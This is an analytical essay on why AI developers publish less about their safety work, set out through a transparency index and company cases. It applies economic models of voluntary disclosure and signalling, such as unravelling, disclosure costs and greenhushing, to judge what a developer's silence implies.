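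The evidence for competition is the most direct. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post based partly on conversations with current and former staff at the main developers, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. In interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the same post describes, people in the self-driving car industry also said their companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

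The accounts from OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Steven Adler, who has left, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said approval got harder to obtain over several years, particularly for a paper that raised a problem without offering a solution. These are a few people's recollections, but the resistance they describe sounds more like concern for the company's reputation than fear of a government.

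Lawsuits probably explain much of the silence about training data. Wan and colleagues point to the many copyright cases against developers, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to claims from customers the model harms. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies they scored published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Fear of liability could explain that gap, but so could marketing, since good capability results help sell a model.

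Companies sometimes cite security to justify more secrecy than they seem to need. Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their models from theft, a subject one would expect to be among the most sensitive, yet both gave security as a reason for withholding other information from the transparency index.

Haste and limited staff time account for some unpublished work too. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there build safety systems but that most of "the work which is done isn't published", and he urged the company to release more. A senior Anthropic researcher said teams there are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Neither suggested that the developer had stopped the work. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also looks more like a result of haste than of a decision to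 hide the results, though its thin safety section is consistent with both explanations.

Developers can move information from one document to another in response to new laws. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and other regulations. The framework covers hacking and harmful manipulation. The capability thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Someone who read only the voluntary policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no framework for hacking risks.

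### Dates and subjects

If politics made developers go quiet, the change should come after January 2025, and some of it does. But the transparency index averaged 37 points in 2023, slightly below its 2025 average, even though the White House was urging developers to make safety commitments at the time. Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies first published in reports they wrote for the index. Fewer companies wrote these reports in 2025, so some of that gain would probably have disappeared whoever was president.

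Political fear also makes it hard to explain what Anthropic did after October 2025. Administration officials had singled it out, yet it went on to publish long risk reports and a 319-page system card with plenty of bad news. Official hostility clearly didn't force it into silence, but one company can't settle the matter, since Anthropic sells itself on safety and might lose more than its rivals by going quiet.

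Timing can be misleading evidence of political pressure. Anthropic loosened some of its safety commitments in February 2026, while its dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. In *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Valerie Foushee called it troubling that Anthropic was reportedly stepping back "in the face of pressure" from the Pentagon. In the introduction, her office attributes the two stories to "separate reports". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic's stated reason was that any developer holding back alone would fall behind its competitors and do little to reduce the overall risk. Even if Foushee is right about the motive, Anthropic was promising less rather than saying less, and it began publishing regular risk reports under the new policy.

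Which subjects a company stops discussing is often more informative than when it stops. A company that feared the Trump administration would be likely to cut material on bias, misinformation or climate before material on weapons and hacking, which officials still treated as legitimate concerns. It might also change its vocabulary but keep the content, as the government did when it renamed the safety institute and enlarged the task force. People of Color in Tech reported that several technology companies removed language about diversity from their websites after the 2024 election.

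Meta's record doesn't fit that pattern. In 2025, it released no technical report for Llama 4 and dropped its list of restricted behaviour, but it still published an estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions from training the model. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nothing about environmental impact. A company trimming its documents to suit the administration would have had more reason to drop the emissions figure than the list of restrictions on helping criminals.

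### Mistral and the limits of the political explanation

Another check is to look at companies outside the United States. The French developer Mistral's score fell 37 points, the most of any company that the transparency index scored in both 2024 and 2025. American politics explains this poorly. A better explanation is that Mistral's flagship model in 2024 had open weights, meaning that anyone could download it, and its flagship in 2025 did not. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually say less about how they built it, and in 2025 Mistral earned none of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources. The changes to the index probably account for some of the rest of the fall.

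French politics doesn't explain the fall much better. Kraus dates France's turn against strict AI rules to late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the costs of complying with the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral". Mistral scored 55 the following May, so it was still fairly open months after its government had come to favor lighter regulation.

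Mistral, which is based in Paris, isn't a perfect comparison, because American politics affects other countries. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of Vance's speech, a change Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). Foreign leaders may also avoid AI policies that would annoy Trump. But Mistral had a new closed model to sell, which gave it enough commercial reason to publish less.

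The American companies in the index also diverged, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29. The seven American companies scored in both years lost about one point on average. Without IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, the average loss was 11 points, still less than a third of Mistral's. If pressure from Washington had been the main cause, most of these companies should have become less open together. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much priority each company gives it, and they argue that business customers have more use for detailed information than consumers do.

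On present evidence, politics accounts for some changes of wording but probably for little of the measured decline in transparency. No one can put a percentage on it, because the index wasn't designed to measure motives. Political caution could also be doing harm that none of these comparisons would detect, for example if a research team drops a study of bias before writing anything down. That is a reason to ask developers specifically about bias, discrimination and misinformation, where the political explanation is most plausible. For a missing report on weapons or loss of control, the first things to check are the company's commercial position, legal exposure and release schedule.

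## When silence should count as bad news: the economics of voluntary disclosure

Outsiders often can't find out why a developer stopped publishing something, but they may still learn from the choice, because a developer with good results usually gains more by publishing than one with bad results. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more than their buyers and companies that know more than their investors. In the simplest models, outsiders should treat silence as the worst possible news. If publishing is costly, or if the company may have nothing to publish, silence is much weaker evidence of bad news.

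### Unravelling

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with scores spread evenly over that range. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it, with proof, for free. It can stay silent, but it can't lie. Outsiders base their trust in a developer on its published score or, if it stays silent, on the average score they expect among silent developers. Every developer wants as much trust as it can get.

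If all of them are silent, outsiders assume 50. Every developer above 50 would then do better by publishing. That leaves silent developers spread from 0 to 50, with an average of 25. Once outsiders work this out, everyone above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unravelling, lowers the average of the silent to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

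A short equation gives the same answer. Let t be the score at which a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing earns it t, and silence earns it the average score of developers below t, which is t/2. The two are equal only when t is 0.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) makes the argument with boxes that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The argument works even if the seller is a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once. Grossman concluded that, under these conditions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

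In the same year, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom states that this result requires communication to be free and the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. The second condition is demanding, because the buyer must be able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

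Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that every unreported piece is no better than the worst reported one. Someone reading a system card that includes only some test results could likewise infer that if the weakest published score is mediocre, the missing ones are probably mediocre or worse.

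### When publishing is costly

In real markets, companies often withhold information. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation in 1983 with a model in which disclosure has a fixed cost. That cost could include the expense of verifying a result or the help that disclosing it gives to rivals. For an AI developer, it could also include political attack.

Call the cost c, and measure it in points of safety quality. A cost of 15 means that publishing hurts the developer as much as a 15-point fall in its perceived safety would. A developer with score t now gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. At the threshold these are equal:

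t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Every developer below 2c stays silent. The average silent developer scores half of that, which is exactly c.

| Disclosure cost | Developers stay silent below | Average score of the silent | Share of above-average developers that are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 0% |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 0% |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 or more | 100 | 50 | 100% |

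If the political penalty for publishing is 15, an outsider who sees a silent developer should lower the estimate of its quality from 50 to 15, and can be sure it scores below 30. If the penalty is 40, the estimate should fall only to 40, and the silent developer might score as high as 79. A heavier penalty therefore makes silence weaker evidence of bad practice and keeps more good practice hidden. At a penalty of 50 or more, nobody publishes, and an outsider learns nothing from silence.

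The precision of the results matters too. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a company more. A developer can more easily keep quiet about a vague or noisy test than about one whose result everyone would know how to interpret.

Disclosure costs also give developers a shared interest in silence. In the model, publishing moves trust from one developer to another but leaves the average at 50. With a disclosure cost of 15, each of the 70% of developers that publish loses 15 points, so developers lose 10.5 points on average. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes on these models, that a company would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. The public may not share that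 preference. If publishing is costly because rivals learn from it, other people gain part of what the company loses.

Smith also reports a common criticism of the model, that the cost should depend on what the company has to disclose. A fixed cost weighs most heavily on mediocre developers, whose results earn them little trust anyway, but political attacks may fall hardest on the developers that do the most safety work. Suppose instead that publishing takes away a fixed share of a developer's score, and that all developers start out silent. If the share is 40%, the best developer publishes because it keeps 60 of its 100 points, more than the 50 it gets for silence, and unravelling then continues down to the worst developer. If the share is 60%, the best developer would keep only 40, so no one has a reason to publish first. A moderate increase in this kind of penalty could therefore silence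 a whole industry at once, including its best members.

### When there may be nothing to publish

A company may also be silent because it has no results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, asked why managers withhold information that rivals couldn't use, such as earnings forecasts. In his model and a later one by Jung and Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, because a manager without news can't prove it.

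Take 100 developers, of which 80 have tested their models and 20 have not. Publishing is free again. The 20 untested developers have to stay silent, and their average quality is 50. The tested developers with scores below t also stay silent. There are 0.8t of them, with an average of t/2. Outsiders see one silent group, whose average is:

(20 × 50 + 0.8t × t/2) ÷ (20 + 0.8t)

A tested developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing t and staying silent and receiving this average. Setting the two equal gives t² + 50t − 2,500 = 0, so t is about 31. If only half the developers have tested, the equation becomes t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and t is about 41.

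| Developers with results | They hide scores below | Silent because untested | Silent because they tested badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 18 | 5 | 17 |
| 80 of 100 | 31 | 20 | 25 |
| 50 of 100 | 41 | 50 | 21 |

In the middle row, the 25 developers that tested badly have an average score of about 15, but outsiders credit them with 31. The untested developers are underrated, because outsiders credit them with 31 too and their average is 50. Even when only 5 developers in 100 are untested, 17 that tested badly can hide among them.

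The threshold in this model is always below 50. The silent group as a whole is always below average, so no developer hides an above-average result. A disclosure cost of 40, however, keeps developers with scores up to 80 silent. So if an outsider thinks a developer has results and a low disclosure cost, silence should count heavily against it. If the two causes combine, for example with 80 developers tested and a disclosure cost of 15, tested developers hide scores below about 48.

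The freedom to hide bad results encourages developers to test, but it also means outsiders never see the worst results. A developer that tests in private can publish a good result and hide a bad one. In the 80-developer example, testing brings it an average rating of about 55, against 31 if it doesn't test. If outsiders could see who had tested, unravelling would force every tested developer to publish. Testing would then bring an average rating of 50, the same as an untested developer would get, so it would do nothing for a developer's reputation. The incentive to test in private also grows as testing spreads. When only half of the developers test, the gain is about 17 points instead of 24.

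This analysis assumes that untested developers are as safe as the rest. That is generous in AI, where failing to test for dangerous abilities is itself poor practice. If outsiders think the 20 untested developers average 30, the threshold falls from 31 to 21 and fewer developers can hide their results. The model also leaves out the most important reason to test, which is to find and fix problems. It omits one reason to avoid testing too, since a plaintiff may later obtain the results.

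Jung and Kwon suggest a way to catch a company that has been hiding something. If investors learn bad news about the company from another source, and it then releases information to show that things aren't as bad as they feared, it probably had that information all along. The same reasoning applies to a developer that responds to an outside report of a dangerous flaw by promptly producing months-old test results. The results were too poor to publish until the report led outsiders to expect worse.

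### How people actually read silence

Unravelling depends on outsiders being suspicious enough. If they keep assuming a score of 50 for every silent developer, everyone below 50 can stay silent. Those developers average 25, so outsiders overrate them by an average of 25 points. If outsiders reason one step further and assume 25, developers below 25 can still stay silent, and outsiders overrate them by an average of 12.5 points.

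*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

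In a column on these experiments, VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". That could be as simple as a notice that a company has declined to publish a result.

Film releases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios usually show films to critics before release, but sometimes they withhold one, which is called a cold opening. Moviegoers should be suspicious of these films, which tend to be below average, as Camerer and Lovallo note in a companion paper. Yet in *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that among 1,303 widely released films, cold opening was associated with 10 to 30% more box-office revenue in the United States. Fans also tended to be disappointed afterwards, as would be expected if some of them hadn't taken the missing reviews as a warning.

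Studios choose which films to withhold, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may explain part of the result. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, gives some reason to think selection isn't the whole explanation. It reports a 15% increase in domestic revenue for withheld films but no increase in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews have usually appeared by the time a film comes out on DVD, so the advantage seems to disappear once the information is available. The draft estimates that moviegoers carry out one or two steps of strategic reasoning, far fewer than full unravelling requires.

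Studios use silence less often than its payoff would suggest. In the draft's sample, they released only 7% of films without showing them to critics first, and Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) puts the share in the published study at about a tenth. The draft explains this by proposing that studios overestimate how sophisticated moviegoers are. If so, some disclosure is a mistake, and companies may disclose less once they learn how little their audience minds silence, as the senders in the laboratory already had.

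Moviegoers find out within two hours whether a film is bad. Someone who relies on an AI developer's safety work may never find out how good it was, or may find out only after an accident. If people learn to be suspicious through repeated feedback, the general public is unlikely to learn to interpret silence about AI safety correctly. Regulators, evaluators and large customers have a better chance because they follow many releases.

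### Whether AI developers fit the models

Unravelling requires results that outsiders can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist, which nobody can. Outsiders can check a developer's report of how often its released model refuses requests on a public test by running the test themselves. They can't easily check a judgement that a model falls short of a threshold for weapons risk, particularly when the developer ran most of the tests, as Anthropic did for its September card. Where outsiders can't verify good news, a careful developer gains less by publishing it, so its silence is weaker evidence of bad results.

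Grossman proposes warranties as a substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see. Buyers should assume that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. In principle, an AI developer could accept financial responsibility for specified harms instead of describing its safeguards. But the worst harms could exceed anything a company could pay. Grossman's main proof also assumes that buyers can't affect whether the product fails, whereas people who use AI models often can, especially those who misuse them.

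The audience must also notice that something is missing. This condition holds well for system cards, because outsiders expect one when a major model comes out, and journalists and watchdogs complain when there isn't one. It holds poorly when a paragraph disappears from a safety framework, since Zhu found that developers' own summaries don't identify most material changes. Developers aren't penalized for these omissions because outsiders don't know about them.

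A developer's history helps outsiders interpret its silence. Once it has published results of a particular test for several models, outsiders know it can run the test and have reason to expect a result. If the result then disappears, "we never tested" is less convincing than it would be from a company that had never reported anything. For established tests at the largest developers, the likelier explanations are that the developer stopped the work, the result was bad, or disclosure costs rose. Smith similarly argues that when managers of listed companies clearly have information, as when they black out parts of contracts they have to file or refuse to give figures on a conference call, disclosure costs are more likely to be the reason they withhold it. The no-results model better fits companies like xAI and Midjourney in 2025, since they shared nothing about their models' risks.

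Some developers publish more bad news than any of these models predict. Smith cites research showing the same in finance, where managers forecast poor earnings more often than the models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about how investors value the company today, but a manager may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit for withholding bad news. Anthropic's unflattering system cards make more sense as an effort to build such a reputation than as an attempt to raise the company's current valuation.

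The assumption that fits worst is that outsiders know the disclosure cost. They can see some of the political attacks and lawsuits but not how much a particular company fears them, and the cost probably differs between companies. Suppose half of developers face a cost of 15 and half a cost of 40, and outsiders can't tell which. They will then estimate every silent developer's score at about 30. Silent developers with low costs actually average only 23 and those with high costs average 35, so outsiders overrate the first group and underrate the second.

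This gives a developer a reason to exaggerate its disclosure cost. If the cost is 15 but the developer persuades outsiders that it is 40, they will credit its silence with 40 points instead of 15, even if its safety work has not changed. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to a developer's claim that politics or litigation prevents it from publishing, unless there is independent evidence of the pressure. If a competitor under the same pressure has published the same kind of result, that should count against the claim.

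## Why a careful developer may hide its safety work: signalling to divided audiences

A developer with good safety results may still lose by publishing them, depending on who reads them. Evidence of heavy safety spending may reassure a customer, but an investor may see wasted money and a politician may see an opponent's agenda. A public document reaches all three. Economists who study signalling (how people with private information convince others of it) have worked out when such a company will speak or stay silent.

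### Costly signals and cheap talk

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain when a signal should be believed. Suppose employers can't observe ability and pay graduates 10 more than other workers. If able workers need at least 6 more in pay to make a degree worth the effort, and less able workers need at least 12, only the able will study. The degree then identifies them, even if it taught them nothing. If the less able needed only 8, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing from the degree. A signal that takes a lot of effort is therefore convincing only if the effort isn't worthwhile for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

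Economists call an outcome separating if good and bad types behave differently, so that outsiders can tell them apart, and pooling if they behave alike.

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is cheap talk, because a careless developer could say the same thing. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie.

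### One message, two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't. This setup fits a developer that has tested a new AI system and could report the results to its investors, a government safety institute or both. Each figure below is invented and shows what the developer gains if that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

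| What the developer found | Institute | Investors | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious problem | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| No serious problem | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In private, the developer benefits from telling the institute the truth whatever it found, so the institute can believe the developer. In public, where investors are also listening, a developer with a serious problem would do better to deny it. The institute knows this and can't trust a public denial. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the investors' presence stops the institute from believing a developer it could have believed in private.

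A second audience can also make a speaker more honest. If the institute's help with a serious problem were worth 6 to the developer instead of 3, the public total would be 1. The developer would tell the truth in public, and investors would learn something they couldn't have believed if told privately. A public statement can even be credible when a private one to either audience wouldn't be. A company may want lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't, but a single public statement can't do both. An AI developer might want customers to think its model is extremely capable and regulators to think it isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

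Confidential reporting can therefore make a developer more honest or less. If the developer was holding back from the regulator because it feared the public's reaction, confidentiality lets it be frank. But if the developer avoided telling each audience what that audience wanted to hear because the public was listening, confidentiality removes that restraint.

A developer may also not know what its audience wants. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) analyses this case. Suppose a supportive audience would give 90 points of goodwill to a developer that spends very heavily on safety and 10 to one that spends almost nothing, while a hostile audience would do the reverse. Both would give 50 to a developer in the middle. If outsiders know that silent developers come from both extremes, either audience will give a silent developer about 50. When the two audiences are equally likely, the heavy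 spender averages about 50 whether it publishes or not, but by staying silent it avoids the risk of getting only 10.

This result requires the company to dislike risk as well as face uncertainty. Otherwise it would care only about the average outcome, and the usual unravelling would follow. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), which summarizes the work, cites evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. This pattern fits the theory, although a famous school may also keep quiet because everyone already knows its rank. If the theory holds for AI, the silent group contains the most careful developers as well as the most careless.

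### Hilton's greenhushing game

Hilton (2025), in *Greenhush and Greenwash*, modelled greenhushing as a game between a company and a buyer, with an investor in the background. The company is either green or brown, and only the company knows which. The buyer would pay more than the asking price for a product known to be green, but less than the asking price for a brown one. The buyer therefore purchases only if the probability that the company is green is at least:

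(price − value of a brown product) ÷ (value of a green product − value of a brown product)

If the price is 10 and the buyer values a green product at 14 and a brown one at 4, the threshold is (10 − 4) ÷ (14 − 4), or 60%.

The company can make a claim that a third party certifies, make an uncertified claim, or say nothing. Saying nothing is free, an uncertified claim costs a little, and a certified claim costs more, especially for a brown company, which has to deceive the certifier. A brown company also pays a penalty if it sells its product on a false claim. The investor lowers a green company's costs only if the company makes a claim.

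Let p be the price, q the buyer's initial estimate of the chance that the company is green, U the cost of an uncertified claim, B the cost of a certificate to a brown company, K the expected penalty, and S the value of the investor's support. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Green company | Brown company | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful certification | Certified claim | Silent | p ≤ B + K |
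| Truthful self-declaration | Uncertified claim | Silent | p ≤ U + K |
| Certified greenwash | Certified claim | Certified claim | p ≥ B + K, and q meets the buyer's threshold |
| Uncertified greenwash | Uncertified claim | Uncertified claim | p ≥ U + K, and q meets the buyer's threshold |
| Greenhushing | Silent | Silent | U ≥ S, and a claim would not change the buyer's decision |

Whether claims are truthful depends on the brown company's incentives. Suppose an uncertified claim costs it 0.5 (U), a certificate costs it 4 (B), and the penalty for a false claim is 7 (K). Getting a certificate under false pretences would bring in 10 but cost 11, so a brown company won't do it and buyers can trust certificates. A false uncertified claim would cost only 7.5, so buyers should not take uncertified claims as proof. If the penalty fell to 4, faking a certificate would be profitable too. If it rose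 to 10, even an uncertified claim would be believable.

If a claim won't change whether the buyer purchases, the green company only has to compare the claim's cost, U, with the value of the investor support it brings in, S. The company greenhushes, or stays silent, when U is at least as large as S. If U is 0.5, for example, the company stays silent when S is 0.3 and speaks when S is 0.8.

A claim can fail to affect the sale because buyers already think well enough of the industry to purchase without evidence, or because they are so sceptical that no claim would persuade them. Scepticism is a plausible reason for greenhushing mainly where no trustworthy certificate exists. If a fake certificate costs a brown company more than it could earn from the sale, buyers have good reason to trust certificates, and a green company has good reason to get one.

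The same costs can also lead to more than one outcome, depending on what buyers expect. If buyers expect green companies to provide certificates, they treat a silent company as brown and don't buy from it. If they expect every company to stay silent, they learn nothing from silence, and a green company loses nothing by staying quiet. Journalists and watchdogs who complain about a missing system card help sustain the expectation that careful developers publish one.

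### Adding a hostile government

In Hilton's game, investor support can be zero but never negative, so no audience punishes a company for being green. However, Smart Meetings' *Speaking Out About Not Speaking Up* quotes Hilton naming the backlash against environmental and social policies as a cause of greenhushing in the United States, with Texas and California "pulling in opposite directions". AI developers faced a similar split in 2025, between California's disclosure law and the federal government's hostility to talk of safety.

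The following extension is this reference's own, not Hilton's. Let H be what a hostile government costs any company that makes a safety claim, through public attacks or lost contracts. Net support is then S − H, and the condition for silence becomes:

U ≥ S − H, or equivalently U + H ≥ S

If H is larger than S, net support is negative and the condition always holds. A careful developer would then be worse off making the claim, even at no cost, if its customers would buy without it.

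The result changes when customers insist on evidence. With the earlier numbers, no investor support and a certificate that costs a green company 2, the company earns 10 − 2 − H by certifying and selling, so it certifies until H exceeds 8. Political hostility should therefore silence developers with undemanding customers long before it silences those whose customers ask for proof. That may help explain why IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, gained points in the 2025 transparency index.

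Hostility can also make a claim more believable. When H is 3, a brown company that fakes an uncertified claim earns 10 − 7 − 0.5 − 3, a loss of 0.5. Without hostility, it would gain 2.5. A green company avoids the penalty of 7 for lying because its claim is true, so it still earns 6.5. So if the government attacks honest and false claims alike, and customers still demand evidence, a developer that keeps talking about safety deserves more trust than it would without the hostility.

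When hostility fades, developers will probably say more about their safety work, but the extra claims may not be true. Hilton points out that stronger investor support can turn greenhushing into greenwashing where penalties for false claims are low. The White House's praise for the companies that signed its safety accord carries a similar risk, because it rewards talking about safety without increasing the penalties for lying.

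### When a good reputation makes publicity less attractive

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* explains why a company might stay silent even when no audience is hostile. In its model, companies have either strong or weak sustainability governance, and outsiders initially assign probability x to a given company being strong. The company chooses a level of publicity, which equals the probability that outsiders will examine it. Weak companies copy the publicity of strong ones, so outsiders can learn about a company's governance only by examining it.

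Examinations make mistakes. A strong company passes with probability α, and a weak one with the lower probability αφ, where φ is a fraction below 1. Take α as 0.8 and φ as 0.5, so that strong companies pass 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. Outsiders then revise their belief using Bayes' rule:

| Reputation before | After passing | After failing | Best level of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
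| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

A strong company with a reputation of 0.5 can expect a reputation of about 0.58 after an examination (0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25), an average gain of 0.08. If its reputation starts at 0.9, passing raises it by only 0.05 and failing lowers it by 0.15, so the average gain is below 0.01.

Publicity also has a direct cost, equal to half the square of its level. Each extra bit of publicity therefore costs an amount equal to the level already reached, and the company should stop when that level matches the average gain from an examination. The general formula is:

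best publicity = αx(1 − x)²(1 − φ)² ÷ [m(1 − αm)], where m = x + φ(1 − x)

Of the four companies in the table, the one with the best reputation chooses the least publicity. But publicity peaks at a reputation of about 0.35 and falls towards zero on both sides, so a company with a reputation of 0.02 would choose about 0.01, much the same as one at 0.9. An outsider who saw only the low publicity couldn't tell the two apart, though one who already knew the company's reputation could.

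The paper, which later tests the idea on 1,512 listed companies, attributes the silence of active companies to the threat that scrutiny poses to their reputations. The formula supports a weaker claim, because in it a strong company always gains something on average from being examined, however good its reputation. A company whose reputation is already near the top says little because it has little left to gain, not because it expects to lose. The model would produce real fear of scrutiny only if the company disliked risk, as it does in Bond and Zeng's theory.

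Better examinations would raise the best level of publicity. If strong companies always passed and weak ones passed half the time, it would double to about 0.17 for a company with a reputation of 0.5, and rise about sixfold to 0.05 for one with a reputation of 0.9. So a well-regarded AI developer should be most willing to publish when it trusts critics and evaluators to recognize good work.

### Punishing half-truths

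Critics are often angrier at a company that claims virtue and falls short than at one that never claimed it. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg denounced BP, which had publicised its work on global warming, while Exxon, a prominent climate sceptic, drew less attention. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models how companies respond to this kind of pressure.

In the model, a company runs two activities, each of which may help or harm the environment. Its manager may not know the results, can publish or withhold any they do know, and can't lie. An activist punishes the company if it announces a success while hiding a failure, but not if it says nothing. Without a penalty, a manager who knows of one success and one failure announces only the success. A heavy enough penalty stops this, and the manager then has to publish both results or neither.

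The company's choice depends on r, the chance that an activity turns out well, and θ, the chance that the manager knows how it turned out. Under a heavy penalty, the company publishes everything if r is below 1 ÷ (2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it. When managers know half of their results, this threshold is about 0.67. A company with an 80% success rate then keeps quiet, because outsiders already expect it to do well and can believe that it has no results to report. When managers know 90% of their results, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the same company publishes everything. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that anti-greenwash campaigns can make good performers with poor internal information "clam up".

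Critics can't accuse a developer of safetywashing if it publishes nothing, so those who attack only misleading reports give developers a reason to stop reporting. Critics can reduce this effect by objecting to missing reports as well. Developers can help by committing in advance to run a fixed set of tests on every model, because outsiders will then know there are results to ask for.

Some companies go further and understate what they have done. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) compared the emissions cuts that 54 American electric utilities reported to a voluntary government registry between 1995 and 2003 with cuts estimated mainly from the fuel they burned. Many utilities were roughly accurate, many overstated their cuts, and many understated them. Lyon said in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely".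 Growing utilities, which needed permits from regulators, tended to exaggerate their cuts, while utilities in deregulated markets, where shareholders' opinions mattered more, tended to understate them, especially when profits were low.

Kim and Lyon infer the motive from these patterns, since nobody asked the managers why they under-reported. They also found that outside scrutiny brought reports closer to the truth. In a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the estimated effect of growth on exaggeration was about a third of what it was in a state with no members. The corresponding effect on understatement was smaller and less certain.

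The study covered only utilities that had chosen to report, so this result may not contradict the theory that scrutiny silences companies. In earlier work, the same researchers found that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join the registry. Scrutiny may therefore produce fewer but more accurate reports. The earlier work also suggests that reporting does not necessarily indicate good practice. Utilities that joined the registry reported cuts even though their overall emissions rose, while those that stayed out reduced theirs.

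### Which AI safety signals are costly enough to believe

*Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, applies the idea of costly signals to AI policy. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender suffers political, reputational or financial damage if it fails to follow through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the two classic kinds in international relations. A sender can sink costs, by spending something it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word.

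By Spence's logic, the total burden of sending a signal matters less than how much heavier that burden would be for a careless developer than for a careful one. The table ranks common AI safety signals on that basis, from most to least convincing. The ranking is a judgement based on the theory, since the burdens are mostly unmeasured.

| Signal | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer |
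|---|---|---|
| Deep access for outside evaluators who are free to publish | Staff time, some risk of leaks and bad press | Much higher, because evaluators may expose missing or poor work |
| Commitments that a court, regulator or customer can enforce | Low, if it meant to comply anyway | High, if someone checks |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Lost sales and ground lost to rivals | Similar, with less benefit in return |
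| Publishing unflattering results | Bad press and political attack | Higher, but only if the results are complete |
| A safety framework the developer can rewrite | Staff time | Little more, if nobody notices the changes |
| Pledges, principles and statements of concern | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Outside access comes first because it works like a certificate in Hilton's game. A careless developer has to either mislead the evaluators or let them report what they find. Access is less convincing if the developer chooses the tests or can stop publication, and the same is true of assessors embedded in the company.

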